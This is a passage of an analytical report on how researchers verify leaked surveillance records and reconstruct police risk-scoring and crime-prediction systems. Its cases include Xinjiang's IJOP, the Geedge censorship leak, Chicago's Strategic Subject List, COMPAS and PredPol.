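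Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 10 percent of the people, or just over 200, but did not accuse any of them of taking part in or planning violence. About one in five of this group had supposedly downloaded or shared extremist material. The rest, roughly 160 people, were relatives of someone who had done so or of someone detained for terrorism or extremism.

Human Rights Watch concluded that the vast majority of people flagged by the IJOP were detained for lawful, non-violent behaviour. The detention reasons given on the list support this for people in the camps. But the list leaves out people officials questioned and then left at home, so it can't show how often a flag led to detention.

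Zenz counted about 23,447 non-Han adults in the Konasheher county files with some record of detention or imprisonment, 12.7 percent of all non-Han adults in the files. The IJOP had recommended just over 10,000 of them for detention or a closer look. Unless many recommendations are missing from the files, more than half were detained or imprisoned without one.

An official who worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that some of the other detentions resulted from arrest quotas. Every area had them, so officials began to arrest people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and to "accuse them of being extremists". Later, the official said, they rarely marked anyone as suspicious. When the system lost track of a villager, they would visit and ask whether he had been working in the fields. If he said yes, they entered that in the app and left.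 The official said that there were too many such tasks to take them all seriously and that "nobody is doing this work properly".

If this account is accurate, a genuine record can still contain false information. "Extremist" may be a label someone used to fill a quota, and "working in the fields" may be an answer the official suggested. Researchers cannot detect such errors by consulting relatives or checking metadata and identity numbers, because the police themselves recorded the false information.

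### The Associated Press investigation

Six people who had worked as officers or administrators in Xinjiang later told the Associated Press (AP) the same thing about quotas as one official, whose account alone would be weak evidence. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports the results of the three-year investigation.

AP's investigation began with a leak from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company. The freelance journalist Yael Grauer obtained over 20,000 of the company's internal emails and a large database through an intermediary. AP also received thousands of pages of classified blueprints and accounts that a whistleblower had taken from Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor that had worked with IBM. ChinaFile contributed more than 4,000 procurement bids, and reporters interviewed over 100 people.

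According to Kang's account of the methods, reporters searched for phone numbers from the leak and checked its contents against public information. Public company records confirmed that Landasoft had resold i2, IBM's software for analysing police data. The claim that Landasoft copied i2 depends on the leaked material, including an email in which a Landasoft project manager wrote that the company's own platform was "developed based on i2". Reporters also used government contracts to check what three engineers remembered about the American products in Xinjiang's police systems.

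Three outside experts judged the classified documents authentic. One of them, Conor Healy of the surveillance research publication IPVM, found them consistent with hundreds of other documents on Chinese government technology and called it "effectively inconceivable" that they were inauthentic. Like the experts who read the Aksu List, Healy was judging whether the documents looked right, and a forger with genuine examples to copy might produce documents that did. But thousands of pages of plans and accounts would take far more work to invent than one spreadsheet.

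The emails also contain details that neither the company nor the police would have wanted to publish. In one exchange, engineers were rushing to fix a software bug so that hundreds of people wrongly classed as high-risk could go free. A forger who wanted to make the system look powerful would have had little reason to invent such a bug.

AP used internal documents, a leaked copy of Landasoft's software and interviews with 16 former police officers, officials and engineers to work out how the system operated. The software drew on a central police database to compile files on much of Xinjiang's population, with tags such as "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned people, calculated risk scores and decided whom to detain. The scores were often out of 100, with points deducted for having a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or being Uyghur. A bearded 30-year-old Uyghur man would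 lose points for all three, regardless of what he had done. Kang does not give the size of the deductions or the threshold for high risk, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores.

According to leaked documents, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week in 2017, and the authorities detained most of them. A former police officer who checked people's identity cards found that cameras had often misidentified them. Yet Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, said officers were told that the people the IJOP listed were "absolutely correct" targets.

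Kang says Landasoft's software powers the IJOP, whereas the purchase notices list a CETC subsidiary as the supplier. Both could be right if CETC held the main contract and Landasoft supplied part of the software, but the article does not explain how the companies divided the work.

IBM replied that it had complied with all laws, and dismissed any dealings it might have had with Chinese agencies as "old, stale interactions". It said it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, had banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and had no record of anyone selling i2 to the Xinjiang police. This does not rule out sales by Chinese resellers, which AP found in emails and marketing posts. But Landasoft signed its contracts with the Xinjiang police in autumn 2015, after IBM says it cut ties. The emails are therefore better evidence that the platform grew out of IBM's software than that IBM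 helped to build it. AP's broader claim, that American companies largely designed and built China's surveillance state, depends more on the Huadi blueprints and on sales by many other companies.

Two of the replies helped to authenticate the emails. AP had found messages showing that Landasoft registered accounts with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure in 2018. Amazon's cloud division said Landasoft had used "very limited cloud services for a brief period", and not for the software in the crackdown. Microsoft said Landasoft had used Azure through a self-service portal. Both companies were playing down the connection, which makes their confirmation that Landasoft was a customer more credible.

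Dell, Cisco, Intel and Thermo Fisher said they followed export rules, Nvidia said it did not work with police in China, and Oracle did not comment on the record. Landasoft and Huadi, the companies best placed to dispute the files, did not respond. The Xinjiang government said it used surveillance technology to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity". It also said it did not target any ethnic group, which is hard to reconcile with a risk score that deducts points for being Uyghur.

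## Can leaked rules be checked against what the system did?

Even a genuine file may describe a test, a plan or a version that the operator later dropped. The leaked files of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet censorship systems to governments, mix such material with records of working equipment. *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), a report by the undercover activist group Justice For Myanmar, uses them to describe Geedge's work for Myanmar's military government. Some files concern a pilot between June and November 2022, and others describe a visit on which technicians presented "test cases" for blocking VPNs and limiting YouTube. The files also include a list of 55 apps to block first and documents that record equipment in 26 data centres of 13 internet companies.

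The documents about data centres are fairly good evidence that Geedge installed its system, but the list of apps shows only what somebody wanted to block. This difference is easy to miss when reporting on the leak. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reported that Geedge "helped the junta block 55 apps". The authorities may well have blocked all 55, but a list of priorities doesn't prove it.

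A second source gave Justice For Myanmar a draft 2023 contract between the communications ministry and an unnamed Chinese company for a "secure web gateway". An inventory of the Geedge files in Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* lists a document whose Chinese title includes the ministry's initials and the letters SWG, and describes it as version 1 of a 2023 draft contract. If this is the same document, the second source adds little to the leak, and even if it isn't, a draft can't show what the ministry signed.

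Investigators can settle whether a rule was in force if they find records the system produced as it ran, such as a log of searches. They can also test some systems live by sending something the rule should catch and watching what happens.

### Eleven million phone searches

In 2019 someone leaked a police database from Urumqi to The Intercept. The 52 GB database has over 1,600 tables and, according to The Intercept (2021), about 250 million rows. It was part of iTap, a system Landasoft built for the city's police. The Intercept's reporters focused on the text of police reports. In 2023 Human Rights Watch analysed a different part, a master list of about 50,000 photo, audio and video files that the police considered "violent and terrorist".

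The police searched for these files with Jingwang Weishi, an app that they forced residents of Urumqi to install. The app computes a hash of each file on the phone, using a standard formula called MD5, and looks for the hash in its list. Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, but changing a single byte does, so the app will miss a video that someone has trimmed or that a messaging service has compressed again. Different files are extremely unlikely to have the same hash by accident. If the app flags a recording of the Quran, it has almost certainly identified the file correctly, and the problem is that the police put the recording on the list.

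The hashes also helped Human Rights Watch show that the list was in use. The Open Technology Fund had reverse-engineered Jingwang Weishi in 2018 and found that it searched for a list of hashes. In 2019 the *New York Times* extracted 73,314 hashes from Fengcai, an app that police put on travellers' phones at the border. The leaked list matched hashes from both apps, and all but 29 of its files were also in Fengcai. The police had therefore distributed the list widely. They were also still adding to it, and Human Rights Watch calculated that it grew by more than 21,000 files in about a year.

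Another table in the database held the search results. Human Rights Watch recognised it because its format exactly matched the output that the Open Technology Fund had described. For each phone, the table gave technical identifying numbers and, if there was a match, the name, size and type of the file. Researchers lacked this kind of evidence for China's anti-fraud app, whose data they could not trace past the phone. Human Rights Watch says that iTap also received data from Fengcai, but the evidence it describes for that app is the shared list of hashes, which shows a connection less strongly than search results would.

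Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app carried out nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones, about nine per phone, in a city of 3.5 million people. It found 11,000 matches, involving over 1,000 different files on about 1,400 phones. Human Rights Watch rounded some of the numbers to keep the authorities from identifying the source of the leak.

In the search results, about one phone in 860 had a match, and only about 2 percent of the files on the master list turned up on any phone. The list includes a documentary about the Tiananmen protests and two episodes of a popular Chinese travel show that refer to the war in Syria. The list alone shows that the police were looking for these programmes, but not whether they caught anyone with them. The search results do not show why matches were so rare. Residents who knew about the app may have deleted files, or their copies may have had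 different hashes.

Human Rights Watch sorted the matches in two ways, by file and by phone, with very different results.

| Material | Share of about 1,000 matched files | Share of about 1,400 flagged phones |
|---|---|---|
| Common religious material | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome content | Nearly 9% | Nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
| Overtly political content | Not given | 6% |
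| Could not be identified | 28% | 48% |

The shares of phones add up to more than 100 percent because one phone can contain several kinds of material.

The best-known figure is that 57 percent of the matched files appeared to be common religious material, including readings of every chapter of the Quran. That percentage counts files rather than people, and because the Quran has 114 chapters, one person with a complete set of recordings could add 114 files to the count. The app found roughly 570 religious files on 170 phones, and 90 violent files on nearly 590 phones. The share of phones is therefore better evidence of whom the searches affected, though the share of files is more useful for working out what the police prohibited.

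Neither set of percentages is exact. Human Rights Watch had the names of the files and the police's labels for them, but not the files themselves. It could not identify some or all of the material on almost half of the phones. Even a violent video is poor evidence that the phone's owner supports terrorism, since the master list includes footage of killings by Mexican drug cartels.

The search results do not show what happened to the owners of the phones, but police reports in the same database can show this in individual cases. The Xinjiang Documentation Project, at the University of British Columbia, describes a collection of more than 400,000 such reports from April 2017 to April 2019. The Intercept (2021) recounts one in which police recovered 168 religious audio files from two couples. The police sent one couple to a re-education camp and transferred the other to a different police bureau.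 The report is good evidence that the police punished people who had religious recordings, but it mentions a laptop, so the phone app may have had nothing to do with the case. To connect a match to a detention, a researcher would have to link a phone's identifying numbers to its owner and then find a report about that person.

### What the Geedge leak contains

On 11 September 2025, the group Enlace Hacktivista published 572 GiB of files from Geedge and the MESA lab, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences where many of Geedge's engineers had trained or worked. Four-fifths of the data is an archive of software packages. The rest includes internal documents, source code and the tickets that engineers use to track problems.

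A coalition of journalists and rights groups had already spent months studying more than 100,000 of the documents. InterSecLab, a research group that made them searchable for the rest of the coalition, found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and an unidentified fifth country. Geedge was also developing similar systems within China, including in Xinjiang. Its systems use deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic as it passes, as well as the addresses. They can also monitor mobile subscribers in real time and apply different censorship rules in different regions.

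According to Global Voices, Geedge's employees in China manage clients' systems remotely, and students at the MESA lab receive data about the clients' internet users. A project in Xinjiang was to test software that maps a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups and browsing. Another feature would send an alert when a chosen person entered a certain area, changed SIM cards or made an international call. These features resemble the IJOP's more than a firewall's, but the files describe them as part of a testing project, so the files are not evidence that police acted on the alerts.

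Other evidence supports the claim that equipment reached Geedge's clients. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) cites trade data showing that a Chinese state-owned company shipped servers to a firm in Pakistan, where screenshots show similar-looking machines. InterSecLab later reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer ADLINK had shipped Geedge 1,708 network appliances in 2019 and 2020. The leaked documents also contain a hardware address, whose first half identifies the manufacturer as ADLINK. The website anoni.net looked up the address again and got the same result, according to its *MADLink (Mandarin Translation) is Live* (2026). The lookup identifies the component's manufacturer but doesn't show what a government used the equipment to block.

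Operational records also go out of date. The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says* reported that Pakistan was "currently blocking about 650,000 web links". Amnesty International's presentation gives the same number from an internal document about the firewall's status on 8 December 2023. The number is good evidence of how many entries the firewall had then, but the total could have changed a lot by 2025.

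### Testing seven million domains

Researchers can check censorship more directly than most police activity, because anyone with an internet connection in the right country can try to open a website. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues did this in *Geedge Cases* (2026) for every domain name they could extract from the leak.

Their program searched documents, source code and its earlier versions, archives, recorded network traffic and the text in images for anything that looked like a domain name, such as "example.com". It found 14,365,453 candidates, but many were not websites. "libstdcpp.so", for instance, is the name of a software file, but .so is also the internet ending for Somalia. The researchers looked up every candidate from an uncensored network and kept the 6,915,266 that had an address.

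They then tested each of these domains 25 times, because some blocks work only intermittently. They ran the tests from Guangzhou and Nanjing in China, and from Myanmar, Pakistan and Algeria. In China they used the domain name system, or DNS, which computers consult to find a website's numerical address. The Great Firewall, China's national censorship system, sends false answers to queries about banned domains. The researchers sent their queries to addresses where no server existed, so any answer had to come from the censor.

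Elsewhere, Sheffey and colleagues began an encrypted connection to each website. The website's name usually travels unencrypted at the start, so a censor can read it and cut the connection. The researchers acknowledge that this test is less reliable, because connections also fail for ordinary reasons. Repeating the test can add errors if a single failure is enough to count a website as blocked. For example, if connections to an unblocked website fail at random once in every 100 attempts, the website has a 22 percent chance of being wrongly counted after 25 attempts. The researchers do not state how many failures they counted as a block, but the method found only 299 blocked domains in Algeria, so random failures can't have produced many errors there.

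| Place | Blocked domains from the leak | Share of the leak's domains | Share of one million popular domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 218,339 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Pakistan | 113,796 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Myanmar | 3,131 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Algeria | 299 | 0.004% | 0.009% |

Across all these places, the researchers found 298,955 blocked domains that were missing from the two standard sources for censorship research. Those sources are Tranco, a ranking of the million most popular domains, and Citizen Lab's lists of websites likely to face censorship. Researchers who tested only those sources would have missed these domains, which made up 93.7 percent of all the blocked domains from the leak.

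The total is weaker evidence that the leak reflects what Geedge's foreign clients block. The leak has almost seven times as many domains as Tranco, a list of popular domains, so it would probably contain many additional blocked ones even if nobody had chosen them with censorship in mind. In China, the leak's domains were four times as likely to be blocked as Tranco's, which suggests a connection with Chinese censorship. But in Pakistan and Myanmar, Tranco's domains were more likely to be blocked than the leak's.

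Sheffey and colleagues did not treat a domain's presence in the leak as proof that it was blocked. They found few blocklists, which Geedge treats as its customers' data, and in their tests they detected blocking for fewer than 5 percent of the leak's domains. The file with the most blocked domains, 57,362, has a code name that refers to Ethiopia and appears to record which websites people visited on a network. The researchers ran no tests in Ethiopia or Kazakhstan because they could not get suitable access there.

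Other files contained popularity rankings for the MESA lab's own research and lists of NordVPN servers. One file, from a project on a mobile network in the Chinese city of Quanzhou, was titled "whitelisted websites", meaning sites the system should let through. Treating the whole leak as a blocklist would have included all of these. The study's results are more precise than its introduction, which describes the extracted domains as "actual commercial censorship targets in four countries".

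A negative test does not show that a rule was never in force. The Quanzhou document dates from 2021, and the operator could have removed a rule before the researchers tested it. The Urumqi search results do not have this problem because they come from the same period as the list.

### Whose firewall blocked it?

If a domain in Geedge's files is blocked, a different system may be blocking it. Wu describes the Great Firewall as an umbrella term for several systems, which different organizations support under separate contracts. Provinces can add their own, as *A Wall Behind A Wall* (Wu, Zohaib and colleagues, 2025) describes in Henan. Pakistan had a firewall from the Canadian company Sandvine before it turned to Geedge, and the first version of the Geedge system reused some of Sandvine's equipment. A website blocked in Pakistan may therefore have been on a blocklist for years before Geedge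 arrived.

To identify the product, researchers need to find a distinctive feature of how it blocks. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, built a working copy of Geedge's main firewall from the leaked code. They looked for quirks in it, including unusual ways of generating random numbers and reading internet traffic, and then looked for the same quirks in the Great Firewall. A firewall that forges replies may have to make up some of the numbers in them, and an unusual random number generator can leave a recognisable pattern in those numbers.

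Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* that researchers matched Geedge's code to only one of the three known DNS injectors, the parts of the Great Firewall that send false DNS answers. So although a false DNS answer in China is excellent evidence of censorship, it does little to show that Geedge's code produced it unless a fingerprint links the two.

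A matching fingerprint may identify a family of related systems rather than a particular product. Geedge's firewall relies on a component called SAPP, which the MESA lab was already deploying on a large scale in 2014, four years before Geedge was founded, so an older MESA system could share some of the firewall's quirks. Cimpanu writes that the Chinese government uses Geedge's device in the Great Firewall, whereas Ablove and colleagues refer more cautiously to "its use and similar deployments".

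### What outsiders can probe

Live probing works if outsiders can give a system an input and observe its response, as they can with national firewalls. *Wallbleed*, a study of the Great Firewall, describes a flaw that made some of the firewall's machines reveal up to 125 bytes of their memory when they censored a specially written DNS query. Researchers took measurements using the flaw for more than two years to study the firewall's internal structure.

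Leaked rules for chat app filters can also be checked, as long as the researcher can open two test accounts. Rules for a phone-search app can be checked only in part. A researcher could put a listed file on a spare phone and record what the app sends. This would show whether the app detects and reports the file, but not how the police respond.

Most police AI can't be probed this way because its responses go only to officials. A researcher in Xinjiang could fill up a borrowed car at a petrol station to test the IJOP's rule about mismatched drivers, but any alert would appear on an official's phone. If nobody came, the researcher wouldn't know whether the rule hadn't been triggered or the official had ignored the alert. If officials did come, they could detain the researcher or the car's owner.

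Systems that score people are harder still to test, because a researcher can't submit an invented person with an identity number, relatives and a police record. The same goes for cameras that check faces against a secret watchlist, and for crime forecasts that depend on years of police data. To learn what these systems did, investigators need internal records like the Urumqi search results, or copies of the scores and predictions, from which they can sometimes infer the rule.

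## Can outsiders work out a scoring rule and its error rate from its outputs?

Outsiders can often work out roughly how a system calculates scores without seeing the program, if they have a file that lists enough people's characteristics next to their scores. To find out how often the system is wrong, they also need a record of what happened afterwards.

### Fitting a formula

Suppose the police in the invented city of Norhaven give residents a risk score, and a leaked file includes these three people:

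| Person | Age | Arrests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 80 |

A and B differ only in age, and ten more years lower the score by 10 points. A and C differ only in arrests, and two arrests raise it by 20. The formula "80 − age + 10 × arrests" fits all three people exactly. But a formula with three adjustable numbers can match almost any three scores, so this fit proves very little. The researcher therefore needs to test the formula on people whose scores were not used to find it. For a 40-year-old with one arrest, it predicts 50. If that person's score in the file is 50, and the formula also matches the scores of hundreds of other people, the researcher has found either the rule or something that gives the same results. If a 25-year-old with one arrest has a score of 85 instead of 65, the formula is missing something.

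Real files seldom fit exactly, so researchers use regression, which looks for the best approximate formula:

score = a + b₁ × age + b₂ × arrests + … + error

Researchers choose a, b₁, b₂ and so on to minimize the sum of the squared errors, then measure the errors on cases they held back.

No amount of data can separate the effects of two inputs that always occur together. Suppose Norhaven's file also counts warning letters, and the police send exactly one letter after each arrest. The rule might add ten points per arrest, ten per letter, or five for each, and every score in the file would be the same. The researcher could predict every score and still not know how the rule would score someone who got a letter by mistake. In real data, two inputs usually overlap only partly, so the researcher can estimate each one's weight, but only imprecisely.

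In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) tested the approach on a rule they already knew. The rule gave people stopped by New York police three points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, one point for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in their clothing. The researchers applied it to 126,457 stops, fitted a stand-in model to the resulting scores, and recovered weights of 3, 1 and 1, with zero for every other characteristic in the data. This was an easy test, because the rule was simple and the data contained everything it used. Kang describes point deductions in Xinjiang for having a beard or being Uyghur, which sound simple enough to recover in the same way if a file of scores leaked.

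### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

From 2012 the Chicago police used a series of models, built at the Illinois Institute of Technology, to predict who would be a victim or offender in a shooting in the next 18 months. The first five versions produced the Strategic Subject List, which scored people from 0 to 500. The police refused for years to explain the scores. In May 2017, after the *Chicago Sun-Times* filed a records request and the Illinois attorney general ruled against the police, the department released a year-old copy of the list with the names removed. It covered 398,684 people but did not include the algorithm.

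At least two teams fitted formulas to the data within weeks. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) estimated that the score fell by about 40 points for each decade of age. Nobody over 30 had a score of 480 or more. Being the victim of a shooting or an assault raised the score much more than arrests for weapons or drugs did, and gang membership hardly affected it. In *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (2017), an analysis for Upturn, Posadas found that age accounted for roughly 89 percent of the variation in scores.

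That figure measures how much of the variation in scores a factor explains, which can differ from how much the factor changes one person's score. The Chicago Police Department said that in the model that replaced the list, having been a shooting victim was the most important factor and age the second. That ranking and the figure could both be right even for the same model, because they measure different things. Suppose having been shot adds 80 points, but only one person in a hundred has been shot. It would greatly raise that person's score but explain very little of the variation among 400,000 people, while age affects everyone's score.

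Tan and colleagues used the same data for a harder test than the New York one. The police said their model used only eight of the 16 characteristics in the file. The researchers gave their stand-in model all 16, and it put weight on the eight that the police had named and none on the others, which included race and sex. This is good evidence that the police had described the inputs correctly. It does not show that the scores were fair, since inputs such as arrests can differ by race for reasons other than people's behaviour.

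The data also showed that some of the police's own beliefs were wrong. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020), one district commander estimated that about 95 percent of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the figure in the data was 16.3 percent. The only training material for commanders described version 3 of the model and listed an input that version 5 no longer had.

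Outsiders made mistakes too. Posadas reported that 133,474 people on the list had never been arrested, and thought this contradicted the police. The inspector general, who could question the police and see their internal systems, found that everyone with a score had been arrested at least once in the previous four years. The arrest columns probably left out some offences, so someone arrested only for a driving offence would have zeros in all of them. The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, although Posadas cited a police order as saying that they were recalculated every day. Nobody could have discovered from a single release that the scores stayed the same.

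### A step missing from the data

One teenager on the list had four drug arrests and had recently been beaten up, but he had never been shot or arrested for a violent crime. He was one of only 153 people on the list with the maximum score of 500, and nothing in the released data explained why. South Side Weekly, a Chicago newspaper, found 240 other people recorded as gang-affiliated who had similar histories.

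Miles Wernick, the engineering professor who designed the algorithm, looked the teenager up in the full version. Wernick said the model first scored people on their own records, then adjusted the scores according to whom the police had arrested them with. A relatively high number of people arrested with the teenager had been involved in shootings. The released data included neither this adjustment nor the dates of past incidents, although the model gave recent incidents more weight.

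The inspector general's list of inputs for version 5 does not include arrests with other people, and Posadas thought the police had dropped them. Wernick's account is better evidence for this case because he had the full list. The two accounts may be compatible if arrests with other people were no longer an input to the first step but still affected the second.

A formula can miss such a step and still look accurate. The *Times* wrote that it could predict scores "very accurately", and the simplest of Tan and colleagues' stand-ins had a typical error of about 17 points out of 500. Suppose a formula with this error had been another 100 points too low for all 153 people at the top, the people the police were supposed to be most interested in. Its typical error, averaged over the whole list in the usual way, would have risen only from 17 to 17.1.

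Tan and colleagues tested for missing inputs. If a hidden input helps predict real events, the people whose scores the stand-in gets most wrong should also tend to be those whose later behaviour is hardest to predict from the available data. For Chicago, the test found little sign that anything important was missing. The test also looks for a pattern across the whole list, so it may miss an adjustment that greatly changes the scores of a few people.

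### How accurate were the Chicago scores?

The *Times* also checked the scores against violence in 2016. More than a third of the people with a score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder that year. The 1,400 people with the highest scores accounted for less than 20 percent of the city's gun violence, although the police chief had said that about 1,400 people were responsible for much of it.

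This was only partly a test of prediction. The data ran to the end of July 2016, so some of the violence had already happened when the model calculated the scores. The *Times* estimated that a man with a score of 460 who was shot in April would have about 20 more points by July. The *Times* considered this effect small, but it makes the list look better at forecasting than it was. A clean test would take scores from one date and count only later events. Wernick said that about a third of the top 400 would be involved in a shooting in the next 18 months. That claim does cover only later events, but it comes from the model's designer.

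If Wernick is right, about two-thirds of even the highest-scoring people would not be involved. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on what the police do with the scores. Offering job training to three people to reach one at serious risk may be worthwhile. But police also visited people on the list to warn them, and the inspector general found that those they visited might face harsher charges if arrested again.

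Error rates for different models are hard to compare, because the models may predict different events. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) trained a newer model on Chicago police records. Almost 13 percent of the 500 people it rated highest were shot within 18 months. This is well below Wernick's one-third, but the 13 percent figure leaves out people involved only as offenders, so it does not show that the newer model is worse.

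The Chicago police shut down their program on 1 November 2019. By that August, they had still not received the model itself from the Illinois Institute of Technology, which had calculated the scores for them, so they could not have run the system without the university. Slides on the National Academies website later described the models as "operationally unsuitable", partly because they were run months or years apart when risk assessments were urgent.

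### COMPAS and the effect of age

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica obtained scores for more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, and compared them with later arrests. After adjusting for age, gender, criminal history and whether people had reoffended, ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white ones to receive a higher risk score, and 77 percent more likely to receive a higher score for violent crime. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

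Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, used the same kind of public data to infer parts of the formula. They found that the score did not seem to fall in a straight line with age, although the model's creator had said that it did. They argued that ProPublica's analysis had also assumed a straight-line relationship. When they removed a curved age effect from the scores, the remainder did not necessarily depend on race.

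A wrong assumption about how age affects a score can make the score appear to depend on race. Suppose a score depends only on age, and is 9 at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 3 at age 40. Half the people in one racial group are 20 and the other half are 40, while everyone in a second group is 30. The average age in both groups is 30, but the average score is 6 in the first and 4 in the second. An analyst who assumes that each year of age changes the score by the same amount would attribute this two-point gap to race, which the rule never uses.

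The qualifier "not necessarily" is needed because Rudin and her colleagues did not show that race has no effect. Tan and colleagues had already fitted a model that allowed the effect of age to be nonlinear, and it still gave Black defendants higher risk, and white defendants lower risk, than later arrests seemed to justify. But neither team had all of COMPAS's inputs, and race in such a model can stand in for a missing input that differs between the groups.

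The public data probably lacked important inputs to the COMPAS score. None of the models Tan and colleagues tried had a typical error much below 2 points on COMPAS's ten-point scale, so a defendant with a score of 5 might have come out as a 3 or a 7. Adding 3,000 people to the data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. These changes would have made much more difference if the problem had been too few cases. The test for missing inputs, which had found little in Chicago, also gave a positive result for COMPAS. The public data are therefore good enough to cast doubt on a particular claim about the formula, but not to reconstruct it.

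Rudin, Wang and Coker also concluded that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed. A fitted formula can help find such cases, because a score far from the formula's prediction is worth checking. But researchers cannot tell from the gap alone whether it comes from a typing mistake or from a legitimate input that they lack. The Chicago teenager's score, for example, looked like an error until Wernick explained it.

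### Two error rates that disagree

ProPublica did not need the formula for the better-known part of its analysis. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* gives the main results. Police arrested 61 percent of those predicted to reoffend within two years, but only 20 percent of those predicted to commit a violent crime went on to do so. COMPAS had about the same overall error rate for Black and white defendants, but it wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders about twice as often as white defendants, and more often mislabelled white defendants as low risk.

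Northpointe defended the score in a technical reply using the standard of "predictive parity", which requires a given label to be right equally often for each group. Both sides' numbers could be correct, as another invented example shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| People labelled high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Of those, people who reoffend | 300 | 150 |
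| Share of high-risk labels that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 40% (200 of 500) | 14% (100 of 700) |

A judge can trust a high-risk label equally in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is nearly three times as likely to get the label in group A as in the other group. The difference arises because more people in group A reoffend, and it would exist even if the score ignored group membership. Which rate matters more is a moral and legal question that reconstructing the formula would not answer. An outsider who reports only one of the two rates gives an incomplete account.

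Mistakes in the data can also affect one rate more than the other. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. This left too many reoffenders in the data, so the 61 percent figure for correct high-risk labels was too high. The mistake had little effect on the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS mislabelled, where ProPublica found the disparity that made the story famous, because that calculation leaves reoffenders out.

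### Millions of predictions on an open server

Outsiders may already know roughly what rule a system uses to predict where crime will happen, but not have its predictions. PredPol, for example, assumes that a crime makes others nearby more likely, as an earthquake does aftershocks. In a 2016 study, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime data from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys found similar drug use among all races. But this was a simulation, and PredPol said it advised police not to use the software for drug crimes.

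The Markup (2021) and Gizmodo obtained the real predictions. A page on the Los Angeles police website linked to a storage server that required no password and held 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions. The reporters kept only predictions for American police agencies with at least six months of data, checked when each agency had used the software, and removed predictions from outside those dates. This left 5.9 million predictions for 38 agencies.

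The reporters' data cleaning helped answer an objection from PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald. He said the files for at least 20 departments included "zombie reports", which the company had generated for internal testing after a department stopped using the software. The reporters had already found and removed predictions with the wrong dates for exactly 20 departments. PredPol also acknowledged that the reports appeared to come from its software, which largely settled whether they were genuine.

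The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reported that the software tended to send police to poorer areas with more Black and Latino residents. In Elgin, Illinois, it made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for the area around one low-income housing complex and 154 for a mostly white area about four miles away. The files also showed that four agencies had used the software to predict drug crimes, which makes Lum and Isaac's simulation more relevant than the company's advice suggested.

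These results describe only where the predictions fell. Singal, in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*, objects that an accurate forecast should be uneven if crime is uneven, and that Black Americans are much more often victims of crime. MacDonald similarly argued that areas with more predictions were those where residents reported more crimes. The objection is correct in that unequal predictions alone cannot show that the software made mistakes, but they are still good evidence of who would bear the burden of extra patrols.

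Checking the predictions against police reports does not fully resolve the dispute either. Federal surveys found that victims reported 40 percent of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes to police in 2020, and that white and wealthier victims of violence were less likely to report. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 robberies, but residents report 50 in one and 30 in the other. Software trained on the reports would send more patrols to the first. Anyone who tested it against new reports would find more robberies there and conclude that the software was right.

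### The test in Plainfield

The reporters could not measure the predictions' accuracy in 2021 because they didn't know which ones police had acted on. If a patrol visits a marked square and no crime follows, either the prediction was wrong or the patrol prevented the crime. PredPol's software recorded these visits, but only two of the 38 agencies released any of the records. Plainfield's showed so few visits that the reporters assumed the records were incomplete.

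Plainfield's officials explained that the police had hardly used the software, which made the same records ideal for a test. Between 25 February and 18 December 2018, the software made 23,760 predictions for the city, or 80 a day. Police cars had been in the marked square at the right time for only 129 of them. The Markup removed these and compared the other 23,631 with crime reports it had obtained from the police.

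A prediction counted as correct if someone reported a crime of the right type in the right place during the right police shift, which lasted just over 11 hours. Because the squares on PredPol's maps were not quite consistent, the reporters enlarged them from 500 to 600 feet on a side, which could only increase the number of correct predictions. The last row of the table is a rough estimate of how squares placed at random would have done.

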